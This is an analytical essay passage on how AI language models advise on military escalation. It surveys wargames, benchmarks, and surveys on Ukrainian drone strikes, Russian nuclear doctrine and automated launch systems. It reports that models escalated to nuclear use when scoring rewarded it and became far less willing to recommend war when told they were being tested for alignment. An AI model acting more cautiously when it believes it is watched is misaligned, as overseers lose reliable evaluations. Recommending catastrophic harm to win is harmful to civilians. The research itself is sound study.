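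The game's rules help to explain this. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a side that wanted its threats to count had a reason to use one. Nuclear combat destroyed much of both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A real leader would be unlikely to consider winning a province through a nuclear exchange a victory. The games therefore show that these models would use nuclear weapons when that helped them win, but are much weaker evidence of how often the models would recommend doing so to a government that cared about its cities.

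How far a game escalated also depended on which models played. Three pairs played a scenario in which allies were watching for signs of weakness. Claude and Gemini reached 850 and finished in 16 turns, and GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

### The effect of deadlines

In nine of the games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 climbed much higher with a deadline. The median of its highest steps was 900, compared with 175 in open-ended games, and it reached 450 in all eight of its appearances, compared with one of six. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude climbed about as high in both conditions, but it won all six of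 its open-ended games against other models and only two of six with a deadline.

One of these games shows that a record of restraint can be misleading. For the first 18 turns of a 20-turn crisis against Gemini, GPT-5.2's actions were mostly milder than its threats. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but used only conventional weapons. On turn 19 Gemini predicted another conventional move, but GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

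The deadline may not fully explain the models' behavior because, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the models read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that, with the regime's survival at stake, "all options must be considered". A model that acted on those texts was partly following its instructions.

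The best evidence for a separate effect comes from a scenario about mining rights. The permits expired after 15 turns, the side with more territory took everything, and the text did not mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still escalated to between 450 and 725 in both of its games and won them. It wrote that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". The deadline, the winner-takes-all rule or both could have caused this escalation.

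Armies often face deadlines in war. They may want to take a town before a ceasefire begins, or before the enemy receives weapons from an ally. If deadlines do make AI advice more aggressive, a tool that gave moderate advice for months could recommend something much harsher in the last days before a truce, when its users have come to trust it.

### The same models answering single questions

When an officer asks a model for advice, the exchange is more like a survey than a 40-turn game. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 76 scenarios about crises that might turn nuclear. In each, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, and asked each model every version of every question five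 times. The full benchmark, which also covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, produced about 380,000 answers.

Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. Random picking would have selected each option 20 per cent of the time, so some models chose threats about as often as chance.

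GPT-5.2 reached step 450 in all of Payne's games with deadlines, yet almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in the benchmark. Among other differences, the benchmark had no scoring, no opponent and no crisis that built up over several turns. The rewards and the growing threat of defeat in Payne's games probably produced much of the difference in results. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by at most 8 percentage points.

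The answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts at the same question matched only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts but not in others. An officer who asks only once cannot see this variation.

Asking a model repeatedly creates a different problem if the staff collects every idea. Suppose the model proposes a nuclear threat in one answer out of five. If five officers each ask it once, the chance that at least one of them gets that proposal is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The staff can reject it, but a tool that produces many options makes it more likely that an extreme one will be discussed, and rejecting that option can make the next most extreme one look moderate.

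The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use. An analyst who uses a model to predict what an enemy will do may want it to reflect such differences.

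### Conventional wars and a war in progress

Most of this research is about nuclear crises, but the decisions in a war like the one in Ukraine are mostly conventional. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Each model received a high or low forecast for each of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7, so the models mostly leaned against war.

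The chance of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other factor, including civilian deaths. An overconfident forecast would therefore push most of them towards recommending war. A model doesn't correct a false estimate of the enemy if staff present it as fact.

Wars also widen through a series of smaller choices. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that students at US universities had used in crisis simulations. The subjects included the Middle East, Taiwan and the dispute over Greenland. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Every model's choices became more severe in the second round. The students escalated too, so the scenarios probably account for part of the rise.

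As the models chose harsher measures, their explanations were still mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, and rarely covered how an opponent would respond. A busy commander who reads the explanation more closely than the proposal could mistake a harsh measure for a cautious one.

Only one of these tests used a war in progress, and it tested forecasts rather than decisions. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) picked 11 moments from the first days of the 2026 Iran war, gave models the news published before each one, and asked what would happen next. The models' training had ended before the war began, so the answers were not in their training data.

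On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked, the models disagreed about the prospects for diplomacy. GPT-5.4 took reports of progress in the talks as a sign that Washington had not given up on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the chances of diplomacy much lower and wrote that the military build-up had "become a trap of Trump's own making". Overall, the models reasoned better about economics and logistics than about politics among many governments. At first, they expected the war to be contained quickly.

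Claude's forecast was right, but its effect as advice would have depended on who received it. Military staff in Tehran could have read it as a reason to prepare or to strike first, while staff in Washington could have read it as an argument that it was too late to stop.

### A model in the role of Russia

None of these tests covers the war in Ukraine. The closest is a wargame that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

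The model kept up pressure over five turns without starting a war or making a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding. Its moves split the allies between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

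Experts on Russia found the simulated Kremlin too rational, since they expect the real one to take sudden and disproportionate steps. But the institute had instructed the model to count the risk of escalation as a penalty, so the model's caution came at least partly from its instructions. A NATO staff that rehearsed a crisis against such a simulated enemy might conclude that Russia is easier to manage than it is, and take risks that the real Russia would punish.

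The model also made mistakes. It justified a safety zone with a maritime treaty that does not provide for such zones, and offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland. The Latvian attaché knew the subject well enough to catch the treaty error.

### Making models less escalatory

The models escalated in Payne's games, where escalation won territory, but the model in Wolfe's game, where escalation carried a penalty, held back. If instructions and rewards have that much influence, users may be able to make models more cautious without retraining them.

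Elbaum and Panter tested this on a simplified version of Rivera and colleagues' wargame. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They tried two kinds of change. One was to lower the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The other was to add a few dozen words to the instructions. They compared the average escalation score per country over ten runs:

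| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes a plan that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on the dangers of escalation reduced its average escalation score by only 8 per cent. Asking it to work out its own ways to de-escalate helped far more. That request also eliminated nuclear attacks, though the unmodified model had launched only about six across ten runs. The simulated countries still escalated over the 14 days, but their score on the last day was about 40 per cent lower than with the unmodified model.

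Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their results support the narrower claim that staffs shouldn't use these models with default settings. They tested one small model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. That omission matters because a staff may drop a cautious instruction once it seems to put them at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 was restrained in Payne's open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model.

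Chupilkin found that adding one sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", cut the models' average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3. All 20 models became less willing, by 5 to 27 points. In nine models, civilian deaths replaced the chance of success as the largest influence, mainly because the chance of success and public support now mattered less.

A defence ministry might buy a model because it performed well in an evaluation that was labelled as a test, but the same model could be more willing to recommend war once a staff uses it for real work. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, also found that some models recommend a nuclear strike much less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

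Anyone who can add a cautious sentence to the instructions for advisory software can also delete it or write an aggressive one. In RAND's wargame with autonomous weapons, players showed resolve by giving their machines more freedom. A staff under pressure could do the same with its advisory software, and the enemy would have no way of noticing.

### Panda and Reddie's criticism

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both work with wargames, argue that games between AI models are not proper wargames. In their view, a wargame exists to study human judgement under pressure, including how players argue, what intelligence they ignore and how they explain themselves afterwards. Games between models provide data on models, but little evidence of how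 human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis.

Panda and Reddie are not surprised that the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private, so a model trained on public texts learns the exaggeration without the doubts. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

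Their criticism is a convincing objection to treating Payne's results as a forecast of how nuclear powers would act, but a weaker one to using such games to examine an AI adviser. A staff that asks an LLM for options needs to know how training on those same one-sided texts biases its advice. Payne gives this as one reason for the study, since armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support and may extend it to assessing escalation.

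Panda and Reddie also misread one of Payne's hypotheses. Payne suggests that RLHF made GPT-5.2 restrained until it faced imminent defeat, but they write that Payne blames RLHF for making models quick to escalate. The behaviour of GPT-4-Base in Rivera and colleagues' wargame fits Payne's hypothesis.

### What a real staff might do with the advice

None of these experiments compared the decisions of human staffs with and without an LLM's advice. In Payne's games the models made all the decisions, in the benchmark they answered alone, and in Wolfe's game the model played the enemy. Jensen and colleagues list tests of people working with models as future research. The models tested are also out of date. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models than the ones Payne tested, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which Chupilkin tested in 2026, had successors by December.

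Some findings will probably hold for later models because they recur across different studies. Small changes in wording or goals change the advice a great deal, and the same question can get different answers. A staff can allow for both by asking several times in different words and comparing the answers before briefing the commander. The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games is much less likely to hold, since it depended heavily on the scoring.

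The effect of AI advice depends on what a staff would propose without it. All three of Lin-Greenberg's MC-12 teams proposed military strikes without any software. If a tool suggests a strike that officers were already going to propose, its advice changes little. It changes more if it gives a hesitant staff an apparently neutral reason to act, or if it wears down the officer who argues for waiting.

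Rare failures matter more when a headquarters consults an AI model often. Suppose a model proposes a dangerously aggressive step in 5 per cent of its answers, the staff passes on one in five of those proposals, and the commander accepts one in five of the proposals passed on. The chance that a single request leads to a dangerous order is then 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. A headquarters that made ten requests a day could expect two such orders in 100 days. If the staff passed on only one proposal in fifty, the expected number would fall to 0.2, the same reduction as if the model proposed such steps a tenth as often.

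A staff could also use a model to slow down its decisions. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to help wargame players think through an adversary's likely responses. In a real headquarters, a model could do the same for a plan that everyone already likes, or propose two milder alternatives. Elbaum and Panter's results suggest that models can produce such alternatives when asked, but asking takes a few minutes, and a staff in a hurry may skip it.

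## Drones, automation and the nuclear threshold

Payne's simulated crises were between two nuclear powers. In the war in Ukraine, only Russia has nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has used cheap drones to hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons and radars that warn Russia of a nuclear attack.

Much of a nuclear arsenal is hard for a drone to harm, because thick concrete protects missile silos and submarines at sea are difficult to find. But bombers often stand in the open, and an early-warning radar is a large building with an exposed antenna. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) points out that widely available satellite images reveal the location of much strategic infrastructure.

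Some of this equipment also serves in conventional war, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. Russia's Tu-95 bombers can carry nuclear cruise missiles, and they also fire conventional ones at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine therefore has an ordinary military reason to destroy them, but Russia may see such an attack as an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces, which would be inadvertent escalation.

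### Strikes on early-warning radars

In late May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked radar stations at Armavir in southern Russia and Orsk, near Kazakhstan. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* reported that a satellite image showed substantial damage at Armavir and that the attack appeared to be the first of its kind. The attack on Orsk apparently failed. Both stations are part of the system meant to detect American nuclear missiles early enough for Russia to launch its own.

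Ukraine's motive for attacking the radars is unclear. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, suggests that the Armavir radar could probably detect some of the American ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. But the radar faced south and covered only a small part of the war zone, and the missiles were already getting through. The Orsk radar is too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine.

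James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, worries mainly that the strikes could weaken Russia's confidence in its warning system. A government that thinks an enemy could destroy its missiles by surprise may launch them on a false or misread alarm. One damaged radar probably did little harm, since the system has some redundancy, but Russia could not know that Ukraine would stop there. Russian leaders might also suspect that Washington had ordered the strikes to prepare for a nuclear war. Acton is sure it had not, but thinks they would at least wonder.

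A second sensor removes most false alarms if it is independent of the first. Early-warning satellites and ground radars can check each other because they detect missiles by different means. If a radar is out of action, there may be nothing to confirm or contradict a satellite's alarm about missiles from the direction the radar covered.

Moscow said nothing publicly about the attacks in the first days, which Acton attributed to embarrassment. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that the United States officially told Kyiv it was concerned. Washington had reason to take the matter seriously, because the first Trump administration had threatened that it might respond with nuclear weapons to an attack on America's own warning system.

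As far as anyone knows, people chose these targets. A program that ranked radars by their value to Russian air defence could also have listed Armavir without noting its nuclear role, and a hurried officer might have approved it. Software can also hold a list of forbidden sites and would apply it more consistently than a tired staff, but it would protect early-warning radars only if someone had put them on the list.

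### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia. Preparations took 18 months, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (Global Rift, 2026). The SBU hid 117 drones in wooden cabins mounted on trucks, according to MoneyOval. The trucks stopped between 1 and 7 kilometres from the bases, the cabin roofs slid open, and the drones flew out.

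Air defences around a bomber base have to stop aircraft and missiles coming from far away. A Russian military Telegram channel noted that these drones appeared inside the minimum range of the bases' air-defence missiles, according to the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems. The drones hit four bases, including Olenya in the Arctic and Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Near a fifth base, Ukrainka, a launch cabin exploded, reportedly before any drone left it.

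Accounts differ on how much of the flying was automated. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, reports that pilots in Ukraine steered the drones through Russia's mobile phone network, using SIM cards installed beforehand. The pilots had live video, and their control signals were hard to pick out from ordinary phone traffic. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* summarises a 404 Media report that the drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program. Such a program can hold a drone steady and fly it along a set route, but it does not normally choose targets.

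Other accounts describe a larger role for AI. Alfaro writes in *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* that the drones carried AI algorithms in case they lost the signal. Grosswald's *The Deep Rear Is Dead* claims that they could recognise the silhouettes of Russian bombers, probably after training on public pictures. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* concludes that nobody steered the drones by hand, partly because their range was short and Ukraine probably had no operators near the bases.

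With a phone link, a pilot can fly a drone from another country. The SBU also published video from the drones, which suggests they were transmitting, since footage stored on board would have been lost when they exploded. People probably flew most of the drones, with software ready to take over when the link failed. Spiderweb therefore depended far more on smuggling and remote control than on AI. A repeat might need more AI, because Russia could switch off mobile networks near its bases, and only drones that recognise a bomber by themselves could still attack.

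The number of aircraft lost is also disputed. The SBU said it had hit 41, according to The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*. Outside analysts, including CSIS in *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* and the open-source intelligence group Tochnyi, found fewer in satellite images and video.

| Who counted | What they counted |
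|---|---|
| SBU | 41 aircraft hit |
| CSIS | At least 8 Tu-95 bombers, 3 Tu-22M3 bombers, 2 A-50 radar planes and 1 transport plane destroyed or damaged, and an uncertain number of Tu-22M3s at a fourth base |
| Tochnyi | 7 Tu-95s and 4 Tu-22M3s lost |
| Grosswald | 8 Tu-95s, 4 Tu-22M3s and 1 transport plane lost |
| Russian defence ministry | Several aircraft on fire, no total |

The independent counts of destroyed bombers are close. Janes (2025), a defence intelligence company, also found four destroyed Tu-95s and a transport plane at Olenya on radar images taken two days later. The SBU's figure may include aircraft with damage that satellites cannot see, but the SBU also had reason to choose the highest number it could defend.

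Ukraine said the 41 aircraft were 34 per cent of Russia's strategic bomber force, which implies a force of about 120. Losing 11 bombers would therefore be a loss of about 9 per cent. That is serious for the air war, because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95. It does much less damage to Russia's ability to destroy an enemy with nuclear weapons, which depends mainly on land-based missiles and submarines.

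### What Russia's doctrine says about drones

Putin had approved a new nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024, about six months before Spiderweb. The official English text, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), sets out five conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons. Two concern ballistic missile launches and attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine's drones could bear on the other three:

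- An enemy attacks Russia or Belarus with conventional weapons and creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity.
- Russia receives "reliable data on the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means" that cross its border. The text names cruise missiles and unmanned vehicles among these means.
- An enemy's actions affect important state or military infrastructure, and its loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

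The doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, so it could apply to the countries that arm Ukraine. The 2020 version set a higher bar for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, which had to threaten "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, concludes that Russia lowered its declared threshold.

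Read literally, the drone condition is now met on many nights, because the doctrine gives no number for a "massive" launch and does not require nuclear warheads. Spiderweb does not meet this condition, because the drones took off inside Russia and never crossed the border in flight. The attacks on the radars fit the infrastructure condition much better.

That third condition may also cover more than explosions. The translation by the US Naval War College's Russia Maritime Studies Institute, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), refers to "a strike" on such sites, but the Foreign Ministry's version refers to "actions", which could include a cyber attack or heavy jamming.

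The conditions allow Russia to use nuclear weapons but don't oblige it to. The president decides, and the doctrine includes the principle of keeping enemies uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear response. Grajewski (2024), in *Russia’s Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn’t a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, argues that the doctrine is mainly useful for manipulation, and that Putin would hardly study its clauses before making a real decision.

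### What Russia did

Russia did not use nuclear weapons after any of these attacks, and according to CEPA its negotiating position did not change after Spiderweb. On 6 June 2025 Russia fired more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukraine, and its defence ministry called the raid a response to what it described as Ukrainian terrorism. But Russia had launched its largest drone raid up to then on the night before Spiderweb, so it is hard to distinguish retaliation from the bombardment already under way.

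Russia also moved its bombers. A spokesman for Ukraine's air force said in November 2026 that the move was meant to protect them and that Russia did not intend to retire them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*. From distant bases, the bombers can reach the European part of Russia within half a day and prepare for another raid on Ukraine.

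Ukraine has kept attacking Russia's strategic bombers. Zelenskyy said on 28 August 2026 that Ukrainian forces had hit a Tu-95 at the Engels air base, according to ta3's *Ukrajinské drony udreli hlboko v Rusku* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers* describes it as one of two Tu-95s that Ukraine disabled within six weeks.

The threats have continued. On 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, published an article on the doctrine in a law journal. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, he linked pre-emptive nuclear use to massed non-nuclear air attacks that could cause industrial or ecological disasters. That description could cover Ukraine's strikes on refineries. Sanders (2026) reported in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red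 line* that Medvedev also wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike.

In the same article, Medvedev wrote that Russia weighs its response against the damage it has suffered, and that it had not yet seen a direct need for nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War reads the article as part of a Kremlin campaign to frighten Western governments into stopping Ukraine's strikes. A government also makes its next threat less believable when it says an enemy has met its conditions for nuclear use and then does nothing.

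### A high threshold or a run of luck?

This record could mean that Russia's real nuclear threshold is much higher than its declared one. Using nuclear weapons would risk war with NATO and would not protect refineries or bombers from drones. Russia can also still fight the war without them. Acton, who opposed the strikes on the radars, thought a nuclear response was unlikely because it would be so disproportionate.

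The other reading is that several dangerous acts happened to end well, which is weak evidence that the next one will. Acton warned in 2024 that an uneventful outcome "should not obscure the potential dangers". On this view, Russia was more likely to respond by raising the alert level of its nuclear forces as a warning. That would have increased the risk of accidents and misread alarms, and outsiders might not have learned of it.

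Attacks that pass without nuclear use are weak evidence that such attacks carry no nuclear risk until there have been many of them. Suppose a type of attack is equally likely to carry no nuclear risk or a 2 per cent risk each time. After three attacks without nuclear use, the probability that this type is risky falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. After 50 attacks it is 27 per cent, and after 300 it is about 0.2 per cent.

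Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones across the border on hundreds of nights, which is good evidence that a "massive launch" of drones does not by itself bring Russia close to nuclear use. But attacks on early-warning radars have been very rare, so the evidence is consistent with almost any estimate of their danger. If each carried a 2 per cent risk, the combined risk from ten more would be about 18 per cent.

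Even 300 quiet nights are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, because they all happened under similar conditions, with Russia's army never close to collapse. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russian lines in southern Ukraine gave way. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November 2022, but its lines in the south did not collapse, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right. Russia might see a raid that it tolerates while advancing very differently if it were losing the war.

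### Petrov and Perimeter

The danger of a damaged warning system depends partly on who or what acts on its alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system indicated incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

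Petrov had two good reasons for doubt. The system showed only five missiles, and a real first strike would have involved far more. Ground radars had also not confirmed the launch. The first reason relied on knowledge of strategy that the program did not have, and the second relied on the kind of radar that Ukraine attacked in 2024.

Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. His superiors might also have doubted the alarm, but they would have had only minutes to act. Better software might have avoided the mistake, but it could also have eliminated Petrov's post or been right so often that the next officer would not question a false alarm.

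The Soviet Union also automated part of its retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. By most accounts, the system could then send up rockets that would broadcast the launch order.

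Perimeter left the final decision to the officer in the bunker, but in practice the machine determined whether the country was under nuclear attack and whether its leaders were dead. Researchers disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, and some form of it may still be active.

A retaliation system such as Perimeter can make a false alarm less dangerous. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even a successful first strike have less reason to launch on warning and can wait to see whether the missiles are real. But the system's own checks can go wrong. A conventional attack that cut communications with Moscow would meet one of Perimeter's two conditions, and only the absence of a nuclear explosion would then keep it from acting.

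### Giving up control to make a threat believable

Perimeter was a defensive system, but Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz are more concerned that a government could use an automated launch system to support an invasion. A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate in kind is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be ruinous for the side that made it. The prospect of ruin would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

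The logic comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a driver scores 1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone, −100 for a crash and 0 if both swerve. If the other driver keeps going with probability q, the expected score is (1 − q) − 100q for keeping straight and −q for swerving, so keeping straight is better only if q is below 1 per cent.

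In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car raises the probability of going straight to nearly 100 per cent, so the other driver should swerve. This fails if the other driver doesn't see it, and if both drivers do it, they crash. Handing a nuclear launch decision to software is similar, although a government could secretly keep a way to switch the system off.

Schwartz and Horowitz used three survey experiments in Britain to test whether such a threat works. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically when they detect a NATO attack. In both, British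 and American intelligence confirm that Putin has given the order.

The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the public and told people outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second, in February 2024, covered about 1,060 and left this out, which made the two versions more alike. The third experiment, in October 2024, used the second survey's milder wording and gave both versions, in random order, to 117 Members of Parliament (MPs).

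| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to defy it | Lower | Slightly lower, but perhaps by chance | Down 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

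Among the public in 2023, the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent when the threat was automated, though 42 to 47 per cent of each group still supported striking Russian forces. The drop among MPs amounts to about ten of the 117, so it deserves some caution.

Automation made the MPs more willing to yield, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure how credible the threat was when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. With nuclear war at stake, greater uncertainty can be a reason to back down even if the best guess stays the same. Or the MPs may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters if the threat was unprecedented.

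Automation did not make people see Russia as a greater threat overall, raise support for military spending or lower support for nuclear disarmament, though Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three effects. Most people already saw Russia as a serious threat after any explicit nuclear threat, which left little room for an increase. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also included a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, explicit threats, automated or not, raised fear of Russia and support for defence spending. Open nuclear threats therefore encourage the other side to rearm, but automating them seems to add little to this effect.

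In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest". The effects would probably be smaller in a real crisis, because in the survey intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on, which is the hardest thing to establish. No government would show an enemy its launch software, and if automated threats work, governments have a reason to bluff about them. If people thought a claim had a 30 per cent chance of being true, and its effect shrank in proportion, the gain of 12.3 points would fall to just under 4.

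If automated threats worked, they would lower the threshold for conventional war. A state that expected its launch software to keep outside powers away could invade a neighbour with less fear of their armies. The Estonian scenario describes this extreme form of the stability-instability paradox. In practice, such an invasion would also require a leader willing to let a computer start a nuclear war over a border state.

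### Who would hand over the decision?

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate nuclear launch or warning depends mainly on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state confident in that ability gains little from automation and takes on the risk of accidents. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles in a surprise attack may accept that risk to ensure it can retaliate. Horowitz therefore expects more caution from the United States than from North Korea or perhaps Pakistan.

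Horowitz treats Russia as a large exception to the cautious group. Russia ought to belong to it because its missiles are in silos, on trucks and in submarines, and an enemy would struggle to destroy them all at once. But Putin has spoken of Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could wait near an enemy's coast. Experts dispute how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Russia has made no pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, unlike the United States, Britain, France and China.

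Horowitz offers two explanations. Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Autocratic governments also tend to distrust their own soldiers, and software cannot refuse an order to launch. But a leader who distrusts subordinates may be just as unwilling to leave the decision to launch to a program, and Russia's doctrine reserves that decision for the president and calls for centralised command.

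If Horowitz is right about second-strike confidence, Ukraine's attacks on the radars matter more than Spiderweb. Russia could never count on bombers parked in the open to survive a surprise attack, but losing its warning radars would make it harder to launch in time and so make automatic retaliation more attractive. The same reasoning applies more strongly to Pakistan, which has a smaller arsenal and whose radars Indian drones attacked in May 2025.

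Drones and AI could also undermine second-strike forces by finding them. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers on land, sensors in narrow seas could detect submarines, and software could combine the data quickly enough to guide an attack. Horowitz doubts that this will work soon. An attacker would have to track nearly every launcher at once, pass on the positions and strike before the launchers moved. At sea, small uncrewed vehicles lack the power and communications to follow submarines for long. Spiderweb does not contradict this, because its targets were stationary. But a government that believed its launchers were visible might automate its response, even if that belief was wrong.

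In Horowitz's model, people at first trust a new technology more than it deserves, then distrust it after accidents, and only later judge it correctly. Putting AI into nuclear warning systems is most dangerous during the first stage, when operators are least likely to question it. Some lasting distrust of an accurate system might be useful, since it would keep officers checking its warnings.

Horowitz argues that the answer depends on how one explains the absence of nuclear war since 1945. If careful planning and training prevented it, armies can probably learn to manage AI in warning systems too, but if luck played a large part, any added complexity is dangerous. Petrov's case supports both views. He reached the right conclusion by sound reasoning, but the Soviet Union had not planned for an officer who would overrule its computer.

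## Rules and channels meant to keep escalation under control

Petrov could stop a false alarm in 1983 because the Soviet warning system sent its alerts to a person. Most rules that governments have proposed for military AI are meant to keep a person in that role, and others give governments a way to talk after something has gone wrong. Very few let one side check what the other side's software does.

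### Human approval of each attack

A rule that a person must approve each attack protects against machine error and automatic exchanges of fire. In the border scenario, it would have held back West's interceptor and East's munition until an officer on each side approved its use. The rule does not address the low cost of using drones, because a person can approve a cheap attack as readily as a program can launch one.

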